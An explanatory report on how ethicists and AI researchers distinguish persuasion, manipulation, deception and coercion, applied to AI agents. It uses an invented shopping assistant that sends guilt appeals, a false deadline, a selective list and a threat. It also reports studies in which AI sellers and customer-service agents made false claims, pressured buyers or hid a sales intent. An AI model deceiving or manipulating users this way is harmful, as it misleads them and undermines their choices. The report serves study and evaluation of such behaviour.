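# Persuasion, manipulation and deception by AI agents: how the kinds of influence are told apart

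## What kinds of influence are there, and why sort them for AI agents?

Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion are ways of changing what people believe or do. Ethicists distinguish them because people accept some and resent others, even when the result is the same. For example, a patient may take a drug because the doctor explained the evidence or because the doctor lied about the diagnosis. The same distinctions now matter for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by talking to people, using tools or both. Most of these agents run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Much of their work is telling people things, such as which product to buy or whether a refund is due.

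### The main terms

*Influence*, the broadest term, means changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. The person being influenced is the *target*. Influence is harmless in itself. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), the philosopher Michael Klenk borrows an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a passenger influences a driver by warning of an obstacle on the road, and nobody minds. Politicians are also supposed to try to win votes, and Klenk writes that what matters is how they do it.

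*Rational persuasion* means openly offering reasons and evidence that the target can weigh, as when a doctor takes a patient through the trial results for a medicine. *Coercion* uses threats or removes options so that only one choice remains reasonable, as when a robber demands money or life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* uses the word in a narrow sense that excludes disapproval and wheedling, though people also apply it loosely to family expectations or the pull of advertising. In both rational persuasion and coercion, the target usually knows what is going on, a similarity that *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) emphasizes.

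As a working definition, *manipulation* is covert influence that exploits weaknesses in the target's decision-making, usually without the target noticing. For example, a shop hangs a very expensive coat by the door so that the next price tag looks modest, and the shopper compares the two prices without realizing it. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert, and everyday speech gives some support to those who think it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure among the tactics that people commonly call manipulative, and nagging is hard to miss.

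*Deception* is influence by causing or maintaining a false belief. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who wants a partner to clean the house and invents a visit from the partner's mother. The partner then reasons correctly from a false premise. Deception doesn't require a lie, or even words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) repeats Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

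*Exploitation* means taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability. John Locke's case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) retells, concerns a ship in distress. Anchors normally sell for 100 pounds, and a merchant charges the captain 5,000 because the captain will have to pay. Nobody has fooled the captain, who has an excellent reason to buy. The wrong lies in the terms. (Definitions of manipulation also speak of "exploiting" weaknesses, but there the verb only means making use of them.)

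Finally, a *nudge* is a deliberate change to the setting in which people make a choice, meant to steer them without forcing them. The term comes from Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, and the standard example is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level. A surgeon also nudges by saying that 90% of patients survive an operation instead of the equally true "10% die". Nudges can also fall into the other categories. Susser and colleagues think that a nutrition label is not manipulative, because it helps people reflect, but that the cafeteria shelf plausibly is, because it is meant to work outside the customer's awareness. They add that the shelf may still be justified.

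### A division from medical ethics

These categories are older than AI. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, with Nancy King, set out the best-known version in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). Medical ethics needed an account of which pressures undermine consent, because doctors need their patients' consent, and consent obtained by fear or trickery is worth little. *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes the resulting scheme as the predominant one in bioethics, with rational persuasion at one end, coercion at the other, and manipulation covering everything in between. As a rough rule, doctors may always persuade by giving reasons but may almost never coerce.

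That left a wide range of influence in the middle. In one case from the 1986 book, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient, unconvinced but intimidated, takes it. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation. Blumenthal-Barby objects that their definition also covers a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture and anyone who flatters a tired spouse into a better mood. Blumenthal-Barby would drop the word "manipulation" and ask in each case whether the influence blocks any options, whether the person knows about it and how it works, and what the relationship between the two parties allows.

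Klenk would keep the labels because there are too many instances of influence to judge one by one, and because sorting them into types lets us see at once what very different-looking cases have in common. Blumenthal-Barby's questions are probably the better tool for a single doctor and patient. But when a system talks to millions of people, somebody has to write the rules beforehand, and they need categories to do it.

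### Five messages from a shopping assistant

One invented case can carry most of the disputes. An AI shopping assistant earns commission whenever a customer changes phone plans. It wants a particular customer to switch (in whatever sense software wants anything), and over the course of a conversation it sends five messages:

- an accurate comparison of what the old plan and the new plan would cost this customer;
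- an open appeal to guilt, to the effect that after so much help the customer really ought to say yes;
- a false claim that the old plan is about to end;
- a list of facts about the available plans, all of them true, which leaves out a cheaper one;
- a threat to cancel the customer's existing discount unless the customer switches.

The cost comparison is rational persuasion. The false claim, if the customer believes it, is deception on the working definition above. The other three messages are harder to classify. The appeal to guilt hides nothing, yet many people would call it manipulative. The selective list contains no false sentence. The threat looks like coercion, but a customer who stands to lose two dollars a month can easily ignore it, and Faden, Beauchamp and King count threats that people can resist as manipulation. Accounts of manipulation and deception disagree about these three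 messages, so this section leaves them unsorted.

In the simulated price negotiations of *EvoEmo* (2025), researchers optimized the emotional tactics of AI sellers for payoff. The sellers began announcing that the price would rise unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and some made false claims about the product's condition or the demand for it. Pressure and falsehood occurred together in these negotiations, but they are different things and a tester has to count them separately. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this in a test of AI customer-service agents. A second model reads each transcript and records false claims under one heading and pressure phrases such as "decide now" under another. It records the pressure even when the agent has also told the customer about the option the customer was owed.

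### What changes when an AI does the talking

Salespeople have long used all five messages, but *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to treat AI conversation as a new risk. First, unlike a billboard, the system can adjust its tactics to each reply. If the customer ignores the cost comparison but hesitates at the word "ending", the next message can press on that point. Second, conversations run long, so influence can proceed in steps too small to notice. Third, people review hardly any of these conversations because there are too many.

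Cost also matters. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, notes that the models produce persuasive text quickly and cheaply, which may draw in people who could not have afforded a campaign before. The models can also ask questions, store the answers and fit the next argument to them. Embarrassment and loss of reputation, which keep many people from arguing a bad case for hours, don't limit the models.

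None of this proves that the influence is strong. Jones and Bergen take several reasons for doubt seriously: advertisers and political campaigns have refined their methods for generations, AI-written messages on two sides of a question may cancel out, and some studies of tailored messages found only a small advantage. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests the influence directly for shopping. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose one title from a real catalogue, to receive afterwards. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored, without telling most of the participants, so choosing at random would lead to a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

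| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored titles near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored titles first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The chat window alone made no reliable difference. Nearly all of the effect came from the instruction to persuade, and the warning and labels reduced it so little that the drop could be chance. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, it was somewhat less persuasive but harder to catch. In that case, 14.6% of readers reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when it persuaded without orders to conceal. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers miss the bias because a chat presents advice and sales pitches in the same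 voice, whereas a search page keeps its advertisements in places that users can learn to skip. Outsiders can hardly check whether they are getting advice or a sales pitch unless they have the system's instructions and logs.

The stakes in this experiment were low because the book was free and sponsorship was random, so a sponsored title was on average no worse than any other. By contrast, someone whom a chatbot talks into the wrong phone plan pays for it every month. The 61% rate also doesn't show whether the chatbot described good books well or used tricks. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of readers who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had met a persuading chatbot. Most of those who had kept the book still kept it, perhaps because they liked it. Judging whether these readers were wronged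 requires knowing what kind of influence was at work, which the size of the effect doesn't show.

### Definitions made for people

The traditional definitions were written with human speakers in mind, and they rely on intention. On the most widely accepted account, to lie is to state something one does not believe, intending someone else to believe it. Deception traditionally means causing a false belief on purpose. Susser and colleagues also include intention in their definition of manipulation.

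The assistant's claim that the old phone plan is ending could have several causes. The model behind the assistant may have picked the line up from sales scripts in its training data, or its developers may have rewarded it for closing sales, which this sentence did. The shop may have told it to get customers to switch by any means, or it may just have got the facts wrong. The customer reads the same sentence in every case, and researchers disagree on whether the model believes or intends anything in any of them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* avoids this question by instructing its judging model to report only what it can observe in the transcript and not to guess at intent. That makes the grading workable, but, as Jones and Bergen point out, a random error then looks the same as a falsehood that appears only when it is advantageous, unless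 there is some further test.

Authors use the word *persuasion* in different senses and do not always say which they mean. Susser and colleagues reserve it for rational persuasion, so in their usage, saying that an assistant persuaded a customer comes close to saying that it did nothing wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues also count manipulation as persuasion, and a few writers include force and threats. Jones and Bergen likewise include manipulation, partly because a person or model instructed to change someone's mind will usually mix good arguments with tricks, and researchers need a word for the mixture. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

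In this report, "persuasion" always means influence that works through the target's thinking and that the target could in principle resist. When an author means only offering reasons, the term used is "rational persuasion".

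## How do Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum tell manipulation from persuasion?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that manipulation is hidden influence. Rational persuasion and coercion both happen in the open, whereas the target of manipulation can't see it, however gentle or forceful it is. The article is a fuller version of the argument in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, which the same three philosophers published that year. The two papers differ on a few points, some of them important.

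### Persuasion and coercion are both open

Susser and colleagues count incentives as persuasion, along with reasons and evidence, as long as people could reasonably turn the incentives down. For example, a car dealership manager who wants the sales staff to work late could point out that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, so late hours mean more commission. The manager could also offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion because the manager openly appeals to what the staff want and leaves the choice to them.

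The manager could also threaten to fire anyone who goes home, or pull out a gun. That would be coercion, since it leaves only one acceptable option. But the staff would still make up their own minds. A threat works only on people who understand it, because someone who hasn't noticed the gun has no reason to obey. Afterwards the staff could explain why they stayed. Some people refuse, and Susser and colleagues mention the Germans who would not give up their Jewish neighbours to the Nazis even under threat of death.

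Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that manipulation interferes with how a person decides. The targets don't fully understand why they acted as they did, and if they find out, they feel "played", whereas victims of coercion feel used. On this account, a quiet hint can be manipulative, but a threat at gunpoint is not. This differs from medical ethics, where manipulation covers the kinds of influence that fall between giving reasons and using force.

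The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell in 2019, notes that bribes, threats and new evidence do not count as manipulation under this definition, because the target can see them. Ohm concedes that people may well feel manipulated by someone acting in plain sight. He still thinks the narrow definition is useful because it gives lawmakers a distinct practice to ban.

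### What the definition requires

In the shorter paper, Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone's decision-making "intentionally and covertly", by "targeting and exploiting" weak points in how that person decides.

Influence counts as manipulation only if the influencer intends both to change what someone does and to keep the influence hidden. People expect things like the weather to sway them without their noticing, but they don't expect someone to be meddling. As Susser and colleagues put it, nobody assumes that they live on the set of *The Truman Show*, a film whose hero doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme.

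For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, manipulation has to be covert, meaning that the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was going on. Sunstein, the co-inventor of the nudge, objects that nobody can say exactly what must be in the open. A government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets does not also explain the psychology that makes them work, and it would be odd to accuse it of hiding something. Susser and colleagues reply that people only need to be able to rely on their ordinary assumptions. Smokers can tell that the health authorities want to put them off smoking, and roughly how the pictures do it. But if alcohol companies had secretly bribed officials to introduce the pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be covert.

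This reply works well for cigarette packets, which people have had years to get used to, but less well for anything new. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether manipulation must hide the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way the message came about. If hiding how the message came about is enough, any message written by an AI without disclosure would count as manipulative. On the ordinary-assumptions test, the answer would presumably depend on whether readers still assume that a person wrote the message, and that assumption is changing.

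The influence also has to act on someone's decision-making. Susser and colleagues exclude "manipulating" the media or an election, except where that means steering individual people. The influence can act on a person's beliefs, desires, emotions or habits. Their test is whether the target is conscious of the influence, not how well the target reasons. Someone can therefore be manipulated while reasoning perfectly, and being swayed by a terrible argument doesn't necessarily mean they were manipulated.

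The vulnerabilities that manipulators exploit can be common to nearly everyone, such as the habit of judging a price against the last one seen. Others come with a person's position in society, such as poverty, or belong to one individual, such as a particular fear. In the shorter paper, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum include exploiting vulnerabilities in their definition of manipulation, but in the longer one they say that hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition. Manipulators exploit weaknesses to influence people without their noticing, and targeting one person's particular weaknesses makes the influence more effective and more worrying.

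Two examples show how much the distinction depends on whether the influence is hidden. In both, you love martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends who don't want to drink alone parade the finest martinis in front of you until you take one. In the second, friends who know that you worry about your weight secretly agree to share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues say that only the second group has manipulated you, even though you agree that you shouldn't drink and the articles led you to the better decision. This standard is demanding, since it seems to imply that someone who leaves a leaflet about smoking where a friend will find it "by chance" is also a manipulator.

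Their verdict on the first group is harder to accept. They say that your friends coerced you if you could not resist the martinis, and that otherwise you gave in to a bad reason. They treat open guilt trips the same way, so a customer who yields to the shopping assistant's appeal to guilt has also simply acted on a bad reason. In the shorter paper, Susser and colleagues instead suspect that the tempter or guilt-tripper was trying to be subtle and failed. That may be true of many guilt trips, but it doesn't fit a tray of martinis that nobody tried to hide. Several philosophers think that open pressure of this kind is still manipulative.

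### Deception and other ways of staying hidden

On this account, someone who gets their partner to clean the house by lying that the partner's mother is coming to visit is manipulating the partner. The lie hides the real reason for the cleaning, which is that the liar wants a clean house. Planting a false belief is one way to hide an influence, so Susser and colleagues call deception a special case of manipulation. In their longer paper, they are slightly more cautious and say that nearly all deception is manipulation.

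A deceived person may still know that someone is trying to influence them. Suppose the dealership manager holds up a convincing fake gun. The staff can see that the manager is trying to make them stay, but they don't know that the threat is empty. Susser and colleagues treat this as deception in the service of manipulation. The same goes for the assistant's false claim that a phone plan is about to end. Customers usually know that a shop wants to sell them something, but they can't see that the reason for hurrying is made up.

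Manipulation doesn't require false beliefs, though, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum don't equate it with deception. It can play on emotion. In an argument with a partner who still feels guilty about something from last week, you can wear down their resolve by mentioning it in passing. Advertisers pay for products to appear casually in films so that viewers associate the products with the life they want.

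A manipulator can also use *cognitive biases*, the unreliable mental shortcuts people use in everyday decisions. People give too much weight to evidence that comes easily to mind, draw different conclusions from the same facts when they are worded differently, and tend to go along with what others have chosen. A manipulator can use any of these tendencies while telling the truth, for instance by reminding someone of a fact that hardly matters.

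Susser and colleagues think that exploiting biases and other weaknesses is now the most alarming form of manipulation, although deception and appeals to emotion were probably more common in the past. They quote the philosopher Joel Rudinow, who observed in 1978 that people hide their weaknesses, even from themselves. Would-be manipulators therefore seldom knew enough about a person to manipulate them without lying. Firms that collect data on millions of people no longer have that difficulty.

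### When a nudge is manipulative

Nudges also make use of how people decide, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum sort them by asking whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or helps to correct one. The nutrition label is in plain view and helps to correct a weakness. The cafeteria shelf is plausibly hidden and exploitative, since customers don't notice the arrangement and it relies on them reaching for whatever is in front of them.

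Some cases fall between persuasion and manipulation. Minnesota truthfully told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, hoping that the rest would pay too. Susser and colleagues call the message "plausibly manipulative", depending on how the state presented it, because residents may not have realized what it was for.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that a manipulative act always does some harm but can still be justified if a greater benefit outweighs it. They count this as an advantage over Sunstein's definition, under which an influence is manipulative if it does not "sufficiently" engage the target's capacity to reflect. Sunstein accepts that hidden manipulation might be justified to rescue a kidnapping victim. Susser and colleagues reply that if tricking the kidnapper was justified, the trick presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it needed to, so by Sunstein's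 definition it wasn't manipulation. Under their own definition, people can agree that someone manipulated the kidnapper and still argue about whether that was right, which helps anyone who has to label cases before judging them.

### Attempted and successful manipulation

The shorter paper is unclear about whether manipulation depends on what the influencer tries to do or on what the target knows, which matters when the target sees through the attempt. Susser and colleagues write there that "attempted covertness" is central to manipulation, but a few lines later they say that, strictly speaking, manipulators succeed only if the target stays unaware.

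The longer paper resolves this by calling manipulation a "success concept". To say that someone manipulated you is to say something about the other person's intentions and also about the effect on you. Taken together, the two papers imply the following:

| Did the influencer try to hide the influence? | Was the target aware of it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Manipulation, if it affected the target's deciding |
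| Yes | Yes | Attempted manipulation |
| No | Yes | Persuasion or coercion |
| No | No | Unnoticed influence, but not manipulation |

A hidden influence can count as manipulation even if it doesn't change what you choose. For example, it still counts if it affected how you came to buy a coat that you would have bought anyway.

Proving that a particular person was manipulated is difficult, because it takes evidence of what both the manipulator and the target had in mind. Susser and colleagues therefore switch to *manipulative practices*, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. An investigator can then examine whether someone tried to conceal the strategy, whether it was meant to exploit weaknesses and how closely it was aimed at individuals. A company that designs a hidden appeal to insecure customers engages in a manipulative practice even if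 a particular customer sees through it. This idea is more useful to regulators, because they can obtain a company's plans more easily than they can find out what everyone who saw an advertisement was thinking.

### The harm to autonomy

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that manipulation always harms *autonomy*, the capacity to make one's own choices. They divide autonomy into competency, the ability to think through the options and act on the result, and authenticity, the ability to endorse one's reasons, on reflection, as one's own. They expect people to be able to explain roughly why they acted if someone asks, but not to examine every move. They accept that everyone is under outside influence all the time, but think people can take account of the influences they know about.

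A hidden influence undermines both parts. It can lead people towards goals they haven't chosen, and even when the goal is their own, they act for reasons they can't recognize. Losing money on things they don't need is a serious harm, but a secondary one that follows from the loss of control.

Well-meant manipulation is therefore harmful too. If a friend secretly steers someone into eating better and exercising, that person is healthier but no longer understands his own behaviour. Susser and colleagues ask readers to imagine that a bad habit they have fought all their lives disappears overnight. Those readers would be glad, but probably also confused and suspicious. Susser and colleagues also quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better.

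These examples make it plausible that people care about how they come to decide. They are weaker evidence of how serious the harm is, because they show only what people would mind if they knew or suspected they were being manipulated, and the most successful manipulation goes undiscovered. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum allow that manipulating someone may be right when nothing else would save that person's life, though they expect such cases to be rare. In the conference paper *Invisible Influence* (2019), Susser, writing alone, left open the possibility that manipulation is always wrong.

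Hidden influence on voters harms the election as well as the individual voters, because elections are supposed to register what citizens have decided for themselves. Susser and colleagues think that Americans put up with a good deal of interference when they shop but should accept less when they vote.

### Why digital systems suit manipulation

Salespeople and campaigners manipulated people long before the internet, but data collection makes manipulation easier by exposing people's weaknesses, including some they don't know they have. Timing can turn an ordinary advertisement into a manipulative one. A banner with a doctor's contact details on a health website is harmless. But Susser and colleagues would condemn it as manipulative if the doctor were a psychiatrist and the advertiser showed it only to people it suspected were depressed, at the hours when they were likely to feel worst.

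Websites and apps can also adapt to what they learn about each user. Susser asks readers to picture a cafeteria that rearranges its shelves for every person who walks in, which would be hard with real shelves but is routine on a screen. For example, when the fitness app Garmin Connect detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed a graph of the decline next to a list of healthy work habits. One item on the list was a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme.

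People also stop noticing an app once they are used to it, and look through it at the news or the map much as they look through a pair of glasses. This makes it easier for a manipulator to hide influence in the app. Scale adds to the problem, because a human manipulator can study only so many people, whereas Facebook had more than two billion monthly users when Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum were writing.

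They test the account on three companies, including Facebook. In 2017 an Australian newspaper, citing a leaked Facebook strategy document, reported that the company could tell from posts and pictures when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless", and that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Susser and colleagues call this practice manipulative "beyond any doubt", because few of the teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement just then. They question only whether Facebook did it. Facebook called the report misleading and said that the research was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target advertisements. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at the company, contradicts this in her written answers to the US Senate, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025). She alleges that emotional targeting was widespread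 during her years there and that the company sold advertisers access to teenagers in a fragile state.

Susser and colleagues reach a mixed verdict on Uber, the ride-hailing company. Its drivers are officially independent, so Uber can't order them to work. It showed them coloured maps that mixed current demand with predictions, which drew drivers towards higher fares that might never appear. Susser and colleagues judge the maps clearly manipulative. Uber also lined up the next passenger before the current trip had ended, and told drivers who were about to log off that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. These tactics exploit drivers' need for time to think and their wish to reach a goal, but the paper doesn't class them as manipulation because drivers can see what is going on. Susser and colleagues would worry if Uber timed the messages to a driver's unpaid bills without the driver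 knowing. The verdicts depend on guesses about what drivers actually understand, which the paper repeatedly qualifies with "likely".

Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz that a few hundred thousand people had taken. It said it could match political messages to each voter's personality. One of its founders, who later became a whistleblower, said the firm had targeted people's "inner demons". Susser and colleagues call this manipulative whatever its effect, though they also think it beyond dispute that the methods "worked, at some level".

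Later findings cast doubt on that confidence. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ended its investigation of Cambridge Analytica in October 2020. It reported that the firm had built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and that its own staff were worried by its leaders' public statements about their influence. The regulator also suggested that the firm had exaggerated how much data it held on each American, according to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*. The firm may still have intended to manipulate voters. But a manipulative practice is one that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, and it is less clear what a reasonable person who had seen these models would have expected.

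### People and firms as the manipulators

In all three cases, the manipulator is a company that uses software on people. Susser writes directly about artificial intelligence, but he treats it as a tool of the designers who decide how to present choices. He notes that large teams build these systems, so perhaps no single person feels responsible for the result, but he insists that the teams are still responsible. He argues that firms should disclose what their systems are for and how they work, and that the law should hold firms to a strict duty of care.

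The requirement of intention fits the Uber example, since someone at the company presumably decided what the map would show. It fits less well when software finds the method. Companies often run automated tests that show visitors different versions of a web page, then adopt whichever sells most. Klenk points out that the winning version may contain a trick, although the company wanted only a page that sells and never chose to trick anyone. Klenk raises this against a different theory of manipulation, but it applies equally to Susser and colleagues' account. An AI agent rewarded for each sale could arrive at the false deadline in the same way. Their concept of a manipulative practice doesn't solve the problem as it stands, because they define it as a practice that can be expected to produce manipulation, and manipulation requires someone who intends to hide the influence.

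The argument about habit also needs adjusting for chatbots. Users notice a chatbot because they read and answer what it writes, but they may overlook its purpose, as most readers apparently did in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Later work on language models has accordingly applied the idea of hiddenness to the system's goal. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes manipulation as "covert optimization for an undisclosed objective".

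## How do Jones and Bergen sort influence by language models?

Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, needed definitions they could apply to experiments. Their December 2024 review covers many studies in which a language model misled people or changed their minds, and the researchers often couldn't tell why the model had written what it did. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation is hard to apply to such results because it requires an intention, so Jones and Bergen kept most of it but left out the word "intentionally". They also arranged the kinds of influence in nested sets, so every case of a narrower kind is also a case of the wider kinds.

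### Six terms, one inside another

- *Influence* means bringing about a change in someone's beliefs or behaviour.
  - *Persuasion* is influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist.
    - *Rational persuasion* is open persuasion by reason, evidence and sound argument.
    - *Manipulation* is covert persuasion that exploits vulnerabilities in how the person decides.
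      - *Deception* is manipulation that works by inducing false beliefs.
        - *Strategic deception* is deception that appears selectively, depending on rewards, incentives or instructions.

Jones and Bergen count influence as persuasion only if it works through a person's thinking and leaves them room to resist. A shop that closes at six influences when its customers come, for example, but doesn't persuade them of anything. Jones and Bergen therefore exclude coercion and exploitation from persuasion and class them as more direct forms of influence.

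"More direct" describes a shove better than a threat, because a threat, like persuasion, works through the victim's decision-making. The requirement that people can resist must therefore be what excludes threats from persuasion. Since a few people defy even threats of death, being able to resist "in principle" presumably means being able to resist without suffering more than one could reasonably ask of a person.

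Jones and Bergen divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which is open and relies on arguments that anyone can examine, and manipulation, which is covert and relies on people's weaknesses. Some persuasion fits neither kind. For example, pressure can be open but contain no argument, and someone can make a sound argument while hiding why they are making it.

Jones and Bergen count influence as deception when it leaves the target with a false belief, whatever the deceiver believes or wants. Strategic deception also requires a pattern in which the system can give the true answer but gives a false one when a reward or an instruction favours it.

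### Why "persuasion" includes manipulation

Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" in a wide sense, unlike Susser and colleagues, partly because they wanted a word for messages that mix good arguments with tricks. "Influence" was too broad because it also includes coercion. They also doubt that a clear line always separates rational persuasion from manipulation, and think experiments may have to settle how far the distinction holds. Their third reason was that most researchers on AI persuasion already used the word in the wide sense.

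An experiment at Google DeepMind illustrates the need for such a word. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured how much conversations with a model changed participants' beliefs and choices. They were studying manipulation, but they called this measure "persuasive efficacy" because the model's messages could contain both honest and manipulative arguments, and a change in a participant's answer doesn't show which kind caused it.

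However, the wide sense of "persuasion" is less informative. A chatbot that persuaded people, in this sense, to choose a sponsored book may have tricked every one of them. A reader who assumes the narrow sense, which excludes trickery, will find the result more reassuring than it is.

Usage still varies. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents a tool for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation and persuasion as overlapping but "not equivalent". They are not equivalent in Jones and Bergen's nested scheme either, but there all manipulation is persuasion.

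The figures in the 2024 review also use the wide sense, covering honest and dishonest messages alike. Jones and Bergen found that AI-written messages were about as persuasive as human ones in most areas, more persuasive than experts' messages in a few, and typically changed people's stated beliefs by 4% to 8%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Akbulut and colleagues cite later experiments in which models were more persuasive than political consultants and than people with a financial incentive to persuade.

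### The five shopping messages

The shopping assistant's accurate cost comparison changes what the customer believes about the two plans, so it is influence. It is persuasion because it works through the customer's thinking and the customer can ignore it, and it is rational persuasion because it offers evidence openly. The customer may not know about the commission, but the comparison still meets Jones and Bergen's standard, which asks for a transparent argument. Akbulut and colleagues also ask for transparent goals, so by their standard the assistant would have to mention the commission.

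The appeal to guilt is also persuasion, since it is meant to influence the customer's decision and the customer can say no. But it doesn't fit any narrower category. It isn't rational persuasion, because past helpfulness is no evidence about phone plans, and it isn't manipulation, because nothing about it is covert.

If the customer believes the false claim that the old plan is ending, the assistant has covertly induced a false belief, which is deception. A tester could check whether the deception is strategic by running the same conversation without the commission. If the assistant then gives the correct date, it was deceiving strategically, but if it repeats the error, it was probably mistaken.

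The list that leaves out a cheaper plan is harder to classify. Jones and Bergen use the selective use of facts as their example of a case with no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. But if the customer concludes that no cheaper plan exists, the list has produced a false belief, even though every sentence in it may be true. Under their definition, this is deception if the omission also counts as covertly exploiting a weakness.

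Threatening to cancel a discount of two dollars a month seems to be persuasion rather than coercion, because the customer has a reasonable way to refuse. It isn't manipulation, because the threat is open. Few people would call a threat rational persuasion, though one could argue that this one is, because the customer receives accurate information about what will happen and can weigh it. Like the appeal to guilt, the threat shows that some persuasion is neither rational persuasion nor manipulation.

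### How Google DeepMind's definitions differ

El-Sayed and colleagues, a group mostly at Google DeepMind that includes Susser, had published a similar scheme in April 2024. They too start with influence, which they divide into persuasion, coercion and exploitation. They describe coercion as offering "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of injury. They concentrated on persuasion and set aside physical coercion and exploitation because there was little evidence of either from AI systems.

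Jones and Bergen's two definitions apply to a system's outputs, meaning the text it produces. Both require that the system generates and communicates the text in a manner likely to convince users to form, strengthen or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. A *rationally persuasive output* must also do this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

A *manipulative output* must also either exploit cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent information, and do so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's autonomy or the quality or integrity of their decision-making.

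The last condition keeps the definition from covering almost everything. A shop has to list its plans in some order, and the first price will affect how customers see the rest, but an ordinary price list hardly degrades anyone's decision. Putting an absurdly expensive plan at the top to distract customers from the fees plausibly does degrade their decisions.

Jones and Bergen define deception by a false belief that someone actually comes to hold, so strictly speaking, a tester with just a transcript can identify only attempted deception. Google DeepMind's definitions are better suited to testing before release because they depend on what is "likely", which a developer can judge before any user has read the text. But the developer has to guess how people will react, and a message that would rush a nervous customer may not affect a more experienced one.

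Facts and sound reasons are not always enough for rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues say in a table note that arguments in a language or technical vocabulary the audience can't understand would be manipulation posing as rational persuasion. An assistant that overwhelms a customer with correct but unintelligible tariff rules would therefore not be using rational persuasion.

The biggest difference is that El-Sayed and colleagues leave covertness out of their definition of manipulative outputs, though they quote the definition that Susser helped to write, which includes it. They draw on Blumenthal-Barby, who distinguishes influence that *bypasses* reason, by working outside a person's awareness, from influence that *counters* reason, by stirring feelings that the person is aware of but that go against their better judgement. An open appeal to guilt can counter reason, so they list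 guilt among the negative emotions that manipulative systems may stimulate, and this gives the assistant's second message a category, which it lacked before.

Jones and Bergen are less consistent about threats. In a footnote, they describe coercion in language as the use of forceful and threatening words, and call it overt, whereas manipulation is covert. But they later list threats as a manipulative strategy, giving the example of an AI system that ends the conversation unless the user complies. The best way to reconcile these passages is to read "irresistible" strictly. A threat is then coercion only if it leaves no reasonable choice, so a threat over two dollars a month is manipulation. This reading agrees with Faden, Beauchamp and King, but it means giving up the claim that manipulation is always covert.

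| Account | Persuasion | Manipulation | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Offering reasons the target can think about and evaluate | Intentional, hidden influence on how someone decides, which exploits their weaknesses | A special case of manipulation that plants false beliefs |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Influence that people can in theory resist, whether rational, manipulative or mixed | Exploiting biases or misrepresenting information in ways likely to damage someone's decision-making | A special case of manipulation that instils false beliefs |
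| Jones and Bergen | Influence through the target's thinking that the target can in principle resist | Covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how someone decides | Manipulation that induces false beliefs, with or without intent |

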